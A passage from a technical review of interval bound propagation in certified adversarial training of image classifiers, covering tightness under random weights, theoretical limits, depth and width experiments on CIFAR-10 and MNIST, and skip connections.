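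This restricts how a network's inputs can affect its outputs. If no weight is zero, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through each hidden neuron. The product of the four path weights contains each layer weight twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. If IBP is exact, the overall effect of an input on an output has the same sign as each path between them. The product of the four overall effects is then also positive, so any three of their signs determine the fourth. For example, if brightening one pixel raises the scores of both "cat" and "truck", brightening any other pixel must raise both scores or lower both.

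With d inputs and d outputs, a designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. Every class must respond to the pixels with the same pattern of signs or its exact reverse. The condition is even stricter in deeper networks because more paths have to agree in sign.

Networks without negative weights satisfy the condition automatically, which explains why Lin and colleagues' penalty on negative weights tightened interval bounds. However, such networks can represent far fewer functions and perform much worse. Zero weights make the condition easier to meet because they remove paths. For example, interval bounds are exact for a layer that only copies each input to its own output.

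In the current version of their paper, Mao and colleagues formalise all their theoretical results and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This shows that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but it doesn't show how well linear layers and random weights describe a real classifier.

### Random weights

Before training, the weights of a network are usually random. Suppose that two layers meet at a hidden layer of n neurons and that all their weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input then reaches each output along n paths, whose weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Many of them cancel, and the average size of their sum is about √(2n/π). IBP adds up the sizes without cancellation, for an average of 2n/π. With 500 hidden neurons, these figures are about 17.8 and 318, so tightness is 0.056.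 The exact formula, in which Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, is

τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)).

This is the ratio of the two expected radii, and individual random networks vary around it. Making a layer four times as wide halves its tightness.

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues group the layers in pairs. Each pair multiplies tightness by at most τ(n), and a leftover layer cannot increase it. A network with L layers and at least n neurons in each hidden layer therefore has tightness of at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. For seven layers, this limit is τ(n)³.

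| Hidden width | Tightness of two layers | Upper limit for seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.308 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.0020 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.00018 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.000022 |

The IBP box of a seven-layer linear network with a width of 500, which Mao and colleagues give for the penultimate layer of CNN7, is at least 5,700 times as wide as the smallest correct box. Extra depth loosens the bounds far more than extra width does. Seven layers of 1,000 neurons have about as many weights as 28 layers of 500, but the upper limit on tightness is about 0.00006 for the wider network and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the deeper one.

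The true values may be much lower than these limits. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) studied random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect a box without stretching it. Interval bounds enclose the tilted box in an upright one, which has to be larger, and the next layer tilts this larger box in turn. Mathematicians who compute guaranteed solutions of differential equations call this the wrapping effect. It also explains the example above, where each layer enlarges the square of permitted pixel values and turns it onto one of its corners.

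With n neurons per layer, each orthogonal layer multiplies IBP's radius by about √(2n/π). The smallest correct box grows by this factor only once, regardless of depth, because successive rotations combine into one. For two layers, the ratio of the smallest box's radius to IBP's matches the tightness given by Mao and colleagues' formula. For seven layers of 500 neurons, the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, since every layer after the first divides it by 17.8. Krukowski and colleagues also tested affine arithmetic, which records how values depend on each other and is exact for linear layers. The looseness therefore comes from IBP's method rather than from the network itself.

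IBP's radius can even grow without limit while the true values stay small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies recurrent models, which apply the same layer at every step of a text, so a long text acts like a deep network. In one example, the layer rotates its state and shrinks it by 15% at each step. The true state never exceeds 4.7 times the input radius, but after 50 steps IBP's radius is more than 22,000 times the input radius. If the layer's matrix is diagonal or has no negative entries, the bounds do not loosen from step to step, which is consistent with the sign condition.

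### Why rescaling the weights does not help

Starting training with smaller weights does not improve tightness. Halving every weight in the two-layer example reduces the true radius from 2 to 0.5 and IBP's radius from 4 to 1, so tightness is still 0.5. The correct class's lead also shrinks by the same factor, so robustness is no easier to prove. The variance of the random weights cancels out of the formulas because it scales both radii equally.

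In 2021 Shi and colleagues proposed initial weights that keep the size of the IBP box roughly constant from layer to layer, and these are now standard in certified training. Mao and colleagues found that adding layers to networks initialized this way hardly changed the IBP loss but made tightness fall exponentially. These weights prevent huge losses at the start of training, but error still accounts for most of the box's size.

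### ReLU networks and trained weights

ReLUs make interval bounds slightly tighter than the width law implies. If the input box is small enough, every ReLU is stable, and the network behaves like a linear network without the inactive neurons. With random weights, about half the neurons are inactive, which halves the effective width and raises tightness by a factor of √2 (about 1.414), to roughly 0.08 for 500 neurons. In simulations on MNIST images, Mao and colleagues found factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

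This result covers only two layers and very small boxes. For deeper ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental. Mao and colleagues varied the width and depth of an untrained CNN7 and found that tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in linear networks. They also compared the small-box approximation with exact calculations for a trained three-layer network on MNIST. The approximation's error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. Exact calculations take too much computation for large networks, so nobody has checked the approximation on them this way.

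The assumption of random weights matters more, because it holds only before training. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training tends to raise the tightness of a linear network. Under their assumptions, a small weight change in the direction that increases tightness fastest never increases the extra loss caused by the perturbation, which is the IBP loss at radius ε minus the ordinary loss. They assume that tightness is the same for every input-output pair, and that weight changes affect the smallest correct box much less, in relative terms, than the IBP box. Few real networks will satisfy these assumptions exactly, and the theorem doesn't determine how far tightness rises. In practice the rise can be very large. One four-layer network had a tightness of 0.80 after IBP training but only 0.001 after adversarial training. The laws for random weights therefore describe how much looseness training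 has to remove, not how much remains afterwards.

### Boxes in a bottleneck

Mao and colleagues argue that wide networks are better for certified training, even though width loosens interval bounds. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so a narrow layer can often keep all the information needed to reconstruct them. But an attacker may change every pixel independently, so the box around an image extends in all d pixel dimensions, and a layer with only k neurons mixes these dimensions.

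One analysis uses a linear network that compresses a picture with d pixels to k numbers and then reconstructs it. The pictures lie in a random k-dimensional subspace, so the network reconstructs each one perfectly, but the box around it grows. For large d, the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 2k/π on average, and the radius of the smallest box that contains every possible output grows by about √(2k/π). With 3,072 pixels and k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. A radius of 8/255 becomes roughly 2 under IBP, although brightness runs only from 0 to 1. A layer with d neurons can avoid any growth by copying its input unchanged.

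The theorem supports width only indirectly. Below full width, the growth increases with k, so a somewhat wider bottleneck makes the box larger. The advantage of full width comes from being able to use simple copying weights, which gradient training may not find. The network in the theorem also has to reconstruct the whole image, whereas a classifier only needs to keep its ten scores in the right order.

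Random subspaces are also a pessimistic model of real pictures. If a layer replaces each square of four pixels with its average and the next layer copies that average back to all four, the number of dimensions falls by three quarters, but the radius of each average is still ε. The box does not grow because the weights are non-negative and each pixel affects only one average. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so this kind of compression can be useful. Mao and colleagues confirmed the predicted growth on synthetic data, but how much the box grows on real pictures remains open. Trained networks provide stronger evidence that width helps.

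### What interval bounds can prove

The laws above describe typical random weights, but a suitable architecture and choice of weights can in principle make IBP nearly precise. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every error δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ and has IBP bounds within δ of the true range on every box.

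One function that Baader and colleagues use as an example equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. It can be written in two ways:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), or ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives a range of −1 to 2 for the first form and the correct range of 0 to 1 for the second. The second form has one more layer of ReLUs, and its outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values. So depth can also tighten interval bounds with the right weights.

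The theorem offers little help in designing an image classifier. Its proof builds the network from small bumps on a grid covering the whole input space. For CIFAR-10 images, even a grid with two points per dimension would have 2³⁰⁷² points. Baader and colleagues leave open how large such a network needs to be and whether training could find it.

Interval bounds cannot be perfectly precise even for some very simple tasks. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three robustly at every radius below 1, because it is positive near the middle point and negative near the outer ones. As a network, it is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −r and r, the true minimum is 1 − r, but IBP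 gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it can prove robustness at the middle point only for r below 0.5.

Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, even a convolutional or residual one, allows IBP proofs at every radius below 1. Any network that is robust up to that limit must output exactly 0 at both −1 and 1, where the classes meet. They also show that whenever two inputs share an output in this way, IBP's bounds for some smaller box strictly between them include that output, so the proof fails at a radius below 1.

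This does not contradict the approximation theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network has IBP proofs for all three points, but no single network has them for every such radius. The impossibility therefore concerns only radii close to 1, near the boundary between classes, and can't by itself explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so far below ordinary accuracy.

A second result of Mirman and colleagues concerns depth more directly. They place points two units apart on a line and give them alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of these points, but IBP cannot prove robustness at radius α for any such network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is 25 points for α = 0.1. Moving outwards along the line, each ReLU that switches on stays on, so ReLUs that switch on further along have to cancel its slope, and IBP adds up the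 sizes of all these slopes. Earlier work they cite showed that networks with two hidden layers can approximate functions with precise interval bounds. A second hidden layer can thus be necessary for interval proofs, even though extra layers loosen the bounds at random weights.

Some of these limits also apply to tighter methods. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on piecewise linear functions. For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact if the function only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. The triangle relaxation can be exact for |x| and other convex functions of one variable, but it does not give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of x and y.

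### Training very wide networks with IBP

Even if a network with good interval bounds exists, training has to find it. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can for a two-class ReLU network with one hidden layer, when training changes only the hidden layer's weights, in infinitely small steps. If the perturbation radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability IBP training produces a network that IBP can prove robust on every training image.

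In this setting, sufficient width alone guarantees that ordinary training succeeds, but the guarantee for IBP training also requires a small radius ε. The number of terms in the IBP bound grows with the number of hidden neurons, m, and scaling the network's output by 1/√m offsets only part of this growth. Wang and colleagues' estimate of the starting loss therefore includes a term proportional to ε√m. Greater width also lets training reduce the loss further while each neuron's weights stay close to their starting values, as the proof requires. This benefit also grows with √m, so it outweighs the larger starting loss only if ε is small. The permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training images, so it is tiny for any realistic dataset.

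Above that radius the theorem gives no guarantee at any width, but it doesn't prove that training must fail. Wang and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits 2 and 5. At a radius of 0.04, the training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues kept the radius fixed throughout training, whereas practical IBP training raises it gradually from zero. With a gradual increase, Mao and colleagues' CNN7 reached 93% certified accuracy on all ten digits at a radius of 0.3. The fixed radius and the shallow network therefore probably explain much of the failure in Wang and colleagues' test, which doesn't establish a general limit on what width can achieve.

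## Depth and width in networks trained for certification

In networks with random weights, interval bounds loosen exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. IBP training removes much of this looseness, so a designer can't choose a network's depth or width from these growth rates alone. Mao and colleagues therefore trained two series of networks with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One series ranged from 3 to 13 layers, and the other kept the seven layers of CNN7 but ranged from half to 16 times its standard width.

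### Fitting the training images

In the depth series, accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell. In the width series, accuracy kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the later gains require many more weights.

Tightness fell quickly between 3 and 7 layers and then rose again. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularisation, in which training restricts the weights more. To keep a deep network's bounds usable, training has to move its weights towards the sign patterns that make IBP exact, which leaves it less freedom to fit the images. In the width series, tightness fell gradually while accuracy rose, so the wider networks needed less restriction.

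Both curves show IBP-certified accuracy on the training set, the share of training images that the network classifies correctly and that IBP alone can prove robust. This measures how well training met its objective, but it is a weaker guide to certified accuracy on new images. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfit strongly, so a gain on training images may not carry over to test images.

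Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For an IBP-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH, IBP proves 54.22% of the test images robust at 2/255 and a complete verifier proves 55.99%. For a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, the figures are 0.62% and 64.41%, so IBP-certified accuracy is almost useless for judging an MTL-IBP network. Newer methods also require less tightness at this radius. On a four-layer network, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.80 after IBP training and 0.18 after SABR training. Extra layers might do less harm under SABR or MTL-IBP, but the depth series used only plain IBP.

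### Wider networks on test images

Mao and colleagues also trained wider versions of CNN7, with four times the standard width on MNIST and twice on the other datasets. They ran a complete verifier on the test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Besides IBP and SABR, they used IBP-R, an older method that adds a weak IBP term to adversarial training. The table shows certified accuracy in percent. Its last column gives the later CTBENCH results for networks of standard width.

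| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard | Wide | Standard, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10 | 98.23 | 98.26 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20 | 98.32 | 98.40 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26 | 93.35 | 93.80 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38 | 93.85 | 93.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 | 63.61 |
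| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 | 35.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 | 35.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 | 19.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 | 20.96 |

With SABR, doubling the width raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but in one setting, plain IBP at 8/255, it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

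Most of these changes are no larger than the differences between repeated runs. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained each standard CNN7 with three random seeds. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was 0.22 points for SABR and 0.68 for IBP at 2/255, and 0.62 for SABR and 0.28 for IBP at 8/255. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, so any one of the IBP and SABR changes on CIFAR-10, including the fall, could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues note that earlier papers typically ran three seeds and reported only the best result.

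Width probably helps a little. The comparisons are more convincing together than individually, because certified accuracy rose in 10 of 11 cases. That would happen less than 1% of the time if width made no difference and the cases were independent.

Random variation is the simpler explanation for the fall at 8/255, but it is also possible that the additional channels went unused. IBP training tends to switch neurons off, since a ReLU that always outputs zero adds nothing to the width of the bounds. CTBENCH found that none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. SABR's gain of 0.83 points at 8/255 is evidence against this explanation, because SABR restricts a network almost as much as IBP does at that radius, with a tightness of 0.95 compared with 0.98 on the four-layer network.

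Widening a network helps much more when it is narrow. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Certified accuracy was 67.7% with 100 neurons per layer, 73.8% with 200 and 79.9% with 400, while tightness fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. CNN7 is already wide enough to get most of this benefit, which is consistent with the flattening of the training-set curve.

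There are fewer test results for depth. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared CNN7 with CNN5, a smaller five-layer network, on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. After IBP training, the verifier failed to certify 771 of the 10,000 test images for CNN5 and 620 for CNN7. It failed on 526 of the same images for both networks, compared with about 48 expected if the failures were independent. Switching from CNN5 to CNN7 therefore gained 245 certified images and lost 94. The results for SABR and MTL-IBP were similar. Because CNN5 is smaller overall, the net gain of 1.5 percentage points may not come from depth alone.

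### How separate tuning changes the comparison

The best training settings can differ between architectures. For example, a wider network has looser interval bounds at the start of training, so it may need a different weight on the IBP loss. If researchers tune only one of two networks, the difference in results reflects the tuning as well as the architecture.

The last column of the table above shows how much tuning can matter. In six of the ten rows where a comparison is possible, the standard CNN7 in CTBENCH has a higher certified accuracy than the earlier wide CNN7. At 2/255, a very small ℓ1 penalty on the weights was enough to raise the certified accuracy of an IBP-trained CNN7 from 55.45% to 55.99%, a gain of 0.54 points, compared with 0.33 points from doubling the width. At 8/255, the same penalty lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%.

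Differences in code can have even larger effects. Mao and colleagues trained CNN5 on MNIST using their own code and an earlier research group's code, both with settings tuned for CNN7. With IBP, certified accuracy was 92.88% using their code and 81.81% using the earlier group's. With MTL-IBP, the gap was only about one percentage point. Because the CTBENCH networks also came from different code, the six better results in the table show that the gains from width are too small to separate from other changes across studies, but not that width is useless.

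Kaulen and colleagues tuned the standard CNN7 further with an automated search over many settings at once, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the training radius. They ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark. The next table compares SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Network | Study | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN7 | Mao and colleagues, 2023 | 79.24% | 62.84% |
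| CNN7, twice as wide | Mao and colleagues, 2023 | 79.89% | 63.28% |
| Standard CNN7 | CTBENCH, 2024 | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| Standard CNN7 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Standard CNN7 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 80.15% | 64.44% |

The wide network has higher clean and certified accuracy than the standard one from the same study. Compared with the CTBENCH network, it has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Both networks from 2026 beat it on both measures without extra width. The difference is far larger on TinyImageNet, where doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 21.21% to 21.36%, while the search found a standard CNN7 with 28.86%.

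Some of the advantage of the 2026 networks comes from choosing settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures, although none had been before retraining. They treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, and most of the gains from width in the first table would fall within that margin.

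Changing the training settings can raise certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues compare sets of networks instead of single ones. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a network with 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy and another with 82% and 63% can both be on the front, but one with 79% and 62% cannot.

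In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tuned five architectures separately: CNN5, CNN9, and narrow, standard and wide versions of CNN7. They used four training methods, including CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. The wide CNN7 gave very good combinations of clean and certified accuracy across the whole range, but other architectures also reached the fronts:

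| Training | Other networks on the front |
|---|---|
| IBP | One standard CNN7, close to the wide networks |
| CROWN-IBP | One CNN5 |
| SABR | Standard CNN7s, more than half of the front |
| MTL-IBP | Three standard CNN7s and one CNN5 |

The standard networks on SABR's front were mostly those with higher certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues do not mention a CNN9 on any front, which is consistent with the earlier training-set experiment, where performance fell beyond seven layers.

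The experiment may underestimate wide networks because the complete verifier had only 300 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may favour smaller models. For the standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10, they found that 100 seconds gave the same fronts as 1,000, but a wide network has more ReLUs and may need longer.

The search could also have put wide networks at a disadvantage. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so the search scored networks by how many images incomplete verifiers could certify, and ran the complete verifier only on the most promising ones. For standard CNN7s at 2/255, the rank correlation between the incomplete and complete verifiers' results was 0.67 for SABR and only 0.33 for MTL-IBP (1 would mean the same order). If wider networks have looser bounds, the search may have discarded some that would have scored well under complete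 verification.

### Capacity is not what limits deeper networks

The fall in accuracy beyond seven layers can't come from a lack of capacity, meaning the range of functions a network can represent. An added layer can copy its input unchanged if each output channel has a single weight of 1, at the centre of the kernel for the matching input channel, and zeros elsewhere. Previous ReLU outputs are never negative, so another ReLU leaves them as they are, and interval bounds pass through the layer without loss. Adding six of these layers to a trained CNN7 would therefore give a 13-layer network with the same IBP-certified accuracy.

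A 13-layer network can thus do at least as well as a seven-layer one, provided that the added layers keep the same shape and batch normalisation leaves the values unchanged. But when Mao and colleagues trained deeper networks from scratch, the results were worse even on the training images, so overfitting can't explain the fall either. Training failed to find the weights that would have matched the shallower network. The rise in tightness beyond seven layers was measured on the restrictive solutions that training did find, so it doesn't show that every good solution for a deep network must be restrictive.

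### Loose bounds at the start of training

A likely reason for this failure is that deep networks start with extremely loose bounds. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) measured the IBP loss of three untrained architectures on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255. PreActResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network.

| Network | IBP loss before training |
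|---|---|
| CNN-5 | 11,100 |
| CNN-7 | 867,000 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |

A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. A very large loss roughly equals the largest lead that the bounds allow a wrong class to have over the correct one. CNN-7 has two more layers than CNN-5 and a loss 78 times as large, which is a factor of about 8.8 per layer. The average factor per layer from CNN-7 to PreActResNet-18 is also about 8.8. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, since the networks also differ in width and connections, but the loss clearly grows exponentially with depth.

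A rough calculation shows where such growth comes from. Suppose a neuron has n inputs, all with the same radius, and random weights with standard deviation σ. IBP adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it multiplies the radius by about nσ√(2/π). If the resulting interval is centred on zero, the ReLU then cuts off its negative half. Per layer, the radius changes by a factor of about

nσ/√(2π).

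Ordinary initialization often uses σ = √(2/n), which keeps the typical size of a neuron's value steady from layer to layer. With this choice, the box grows by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. A 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input channels has n = 576, so the factor is about 13.5 per layer and about six million over six layers.

Shi and colleagues (2021) prevent this growth by initializing the network with much smaller random weights. In the formula above, the box keeps its size if σ = √(2π)/n, which is 13.5 times smaller than the ordinary value when n = 576. But smaller weights do not make the bounds tighter.

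Mao and colleagues trained their networks with this initialization, but accuracy still fell beyond seven layers, so a huge starting loss can't be the only reason deeper networks do worse. The bounds are still looser than the true range, and training has to remove much more of this looseness in a deep network.

### Batch normalisation

Shi and colleagues also added batch normalisation before every ReLU. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this helps by reducing the imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Without it, training can shrink the bounds by pushing a neuron's input below zero for nearly all images. The neuron then outputs zero for those images and is hard to reactivate. Batch normalisation subtracts the channel's average, which makes it harder for a whole channel to stay below zero.

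Batch normalisation can also cancel the effect of small starting weights. If a layer's weights are 13.5 times smaller, its outputs vary 13.5 times less across the batch. Batch normalisation divides by this smaller spread, which enlarges both the values and the box 13.5 times. This happens only if it uses statistics from the current batch. In evaluation mode, an untrained network usually has default statistics that leave the values unchanged. A difference in which statistics were used, or in the initial weights, could explain why De Palma and colleagues found a steep rise in the loss with depth when Mao and colleagues found almost none.

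A fault in earlier implementations made such comparisons even less reliable. When a batch doesn't fit into memory, researchers often split it into parts and add up the gradients. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found code that normalised each part with its own statistics instead of those of the full batch. Wide networks need more memory, so this fault could affect them more often, though nobody has measured how much it changed the published results for width.

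The other fault made the statistics change within a training step. The clean loss and the robust loss were therefore computed on slightly different networks, so trainers could not combine them properly. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch and used them for the clean loss, the attack and the interval bounds. This let them give the clean loss some weight in training, which considerably raised both clean and certified accuracy at small radii.

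### Changing the loss for a deeper network

The experiments of De Palma and colleagues on PreActResNet-18 show more directly that optimisation can be the obstacle. They trained it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs, without the precautions usual for CNN7, such as a first phase of ordinary training. Training with IBP alone ended in numerical errors. MTL-IBP ran, but IBP could prove almost none of the validation images robust. A related loss called Exp-IBP reached an IBP-certified accuracy of almost 20% on the same architecture. It multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

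(attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α.

The difference comes from how the two losses respond to enormous bounds. In the Exp-IBP run, the IBP loss began above 10¹⁷. MTL-IBP needs a tiny α to keep such a loss from overwhelming everything else, and one of the settings was 10⁻¹⁵. With that α, the IBP term starts at about 100, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 45, the term is less than 10⁻¹³ and no longer affects training, although a loss of 45 is still far too high to prove anything. In Exp-IBP with α = 0.1, halving the IBP loss always lowers the total by about 7%, whether the IBP loss is 10¹⁷ or 10. The IBP loss in the Exp-IBP run fell to 2.67 by the second epoch.

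Gradually increasing both α and the radius allowed MTL-IBP to use a final α of 10⁻⁶. The lowest IBP loss it reached fell from 44.5 to 9.9, which is still too high for certification. The architecture was the same throughout, so a lack of capacity did not cause MTL-IBP's failure. Earlier work found that the two losses reached about the same certified accuracy on CNN-7, where the bounds start out much smaller.

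PreActResNet-18's result of almost 20% is still far below the 35% that CNN7 reaches at this radius, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In CTBENCH, CNN7 was trained for 240 epochs and verified with a complete verifier, while PreActResNet-18 was trained for 30 epochs and verified only with IBP. De Palma and colleagues also trained all three architectures with the same short schedule at 24/255, tuning Exp-IBP for robust accuracy under AutoAttack. CNN-5 reached 15.3%, CNN-7 14.5% and PreActResNet-18 13.7%. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.4 and 1.3 points, so the order is uncertain, but the deeper networks showed no advantage.

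## Skip connections

An added layer can in principle copy its input unchanged, but IBP training did not produce weights that do this in networks with more than seven layers. A skip connection builds the copying into the architecture, because a residual block x + F(x) passes its input on almost unchanged when F(x) is small. For the same reason, skip connections make ordinary networks with dozens of layers much easier to train.

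### Interval bounds at the addition

The simplest residual block has a single linear layer with weights W and no ReLU, so y = x + Wx. With I for the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, this equals (I + W)x. The output radii are

|I + W|ε for the smallest correct box, and (I + |W|)ε for the IBP box.

For a skip connection that outputs x + Wx, interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds x and Wx separately and then adds the bounds, as if the two could vary independently. Suppose x is a single number between −1 and 1, and W is −1. The output x − x is always 0, but IBP adds two ranges of −1 to 1 and returns −2 to 2.

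The two formulas differ only on the diagonal, where a neuron's weight w connects it to its own copy. They agree if w is positive or zero, but if w is negative, IBP's radius is too large by 2ε·min(1, |w|). This excess is relatively small in a wide layer. Each output of a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input channels has 576 weights, and only one of them is on the diagonal. With ordinary random weights, the 576 weights add about 27ε to IBP's radius, and the average excess is about 0.05ε.

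Most residual blocks have two convolutions with a ReLU between them. Without the ReLU, IBP's radius for such a block would be (I + |W₂||W₁|)ε, and nearly all the error would come from the product |W₂||W₁|, as in any pair of layers. If the block is purely linear, merging the skip connection into one layer with weights I + W avoids the error from the addition. LiResNet, a later design with a built-in Lipschitz bound, does this.

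Skip connections can also keep interval bounds tight. Suppose every input of a block x + F(x) has radius 1 and IBP gives F(x) a radius of s. IBP then gives the block's output a radius of 1 + s. The true radius is at least 1 − s, because F can cancel at most s of the change in x. Tightness, the true radius divided by IBP's, is therefore at least (1 − s)/(1 + s), or 0.82 for s = 0.1. If each of ten successive blocks adds 2% to IBP's radius, their combined tightness is still at least 0.64. A plain chain of 20 convolutions could match this only if its layers came close to copying their inputs.

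F can be useful even when s is small, because s measures only how much F varies within the box around one picture. F can still differ greatly between a picture of a cat and one of a truck.

At the start of training, however, s is not small. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an initialization for certified training that keeps the box the same size from layer to layer. With this initialization, F(x) in a residual block has the same radius as x, so each addition doubles the box's radius, and eight blocks enlarge it 256 times. Halving the weights after each addition stops this growth but does not change the tightness. With ordinary starting weights, the box grows far more, which may help explain the enormous starting loss of De Palma and colleagues' PreActResNet-18.

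### Linear bounds and their cost

A verifier can avoid losing precision at the addition by keeping x as a symbol until the end. The output in the example is then x − x, which cancels to zero before the verifier substitutes any numbers.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to networks with arbitrary connections. Its backward method starts at an output and works back to the input image, replacing each neuron with a linear bound in terms of the neurons that feed it. Where paths meet, it adds their coefficients. In the example, the skip connection contributes +1 to the coefficient of x and the layer contributes −1, for a total of 0. The method must collect the coefficients from every path before moving past x, so it counts how many are still missing.

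ReLUs bring some of the error back. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the block compute

y = x + ReLU(−x).

For x between −1 and 1, a residual block that computes x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), so its true range is 0 to 1, while interval bound propagation (IBP) gives −1 to 2. The upper line of the triangle relaxation for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. Adding x gives (1 + x)/2, which is at most 1, so the upper bound is exact. For the lower bound, the verifier may use any line −ax with a between 0 and 1. The resulting bound is 0, which is exact, when a = 1, but only −1 when a = 0. Linear bounds therefore recover some or all of the precision that IBP loses here, depending on the choice of lower line.

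The backward method takes more computation than IBP. IBP stores two numbers per neuron, while the backward method needs a coefficient for each combination of neuron and output score, so its computation grows with the number of classes, from ten on CIFAR-10 to 200 on TinyImageNet. It also needs the input range of every ReLU before it can draw the lines. Computing these ranges with the same method would take a backward pass for every hidden neuron, which is far too slow for training.

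Xu and colleagues therefore followed CROWN-IBP and used the backward method only for the output. This compromise recovers only part of the precision that IBP loses at each skip connection. Suppose a ReLU takes y = x − x as its input. IBP gives y a range of −2 to 2, so the verifier treats the ReLU as unstable and uses the upper line y/2 + 1. The backward pass then cancels the x terms and returns an upper bound of 1. IBP alone would return 2, and the true value is 0.

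Xu and colleagues computed a bound on the training loss, a single number, instead of on every class score, so that the computation would not depend on the number of classes. They call this loss fusion. Their test networks included a ResNeXt, a residual network whose blocks split a convolution into parallel groups. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of IBP training took 2.2 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. With linear bounds, an epoch took 9.0 times as long without loss fusion and 3.8 times as long with it. Training a wide residual network at the same batch size ran out of memory without loss fusion.

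### Residual networks in certified training

Before this work, researchers had to derive linear bounds by hand for each kind of architecture. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018) did so for a convolutional residual network. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) then trained much larger residual networks, mainly with interval bounds. The smallest of these, ResNet-Tiny, resembled the 2018 network but had more and wider layers.

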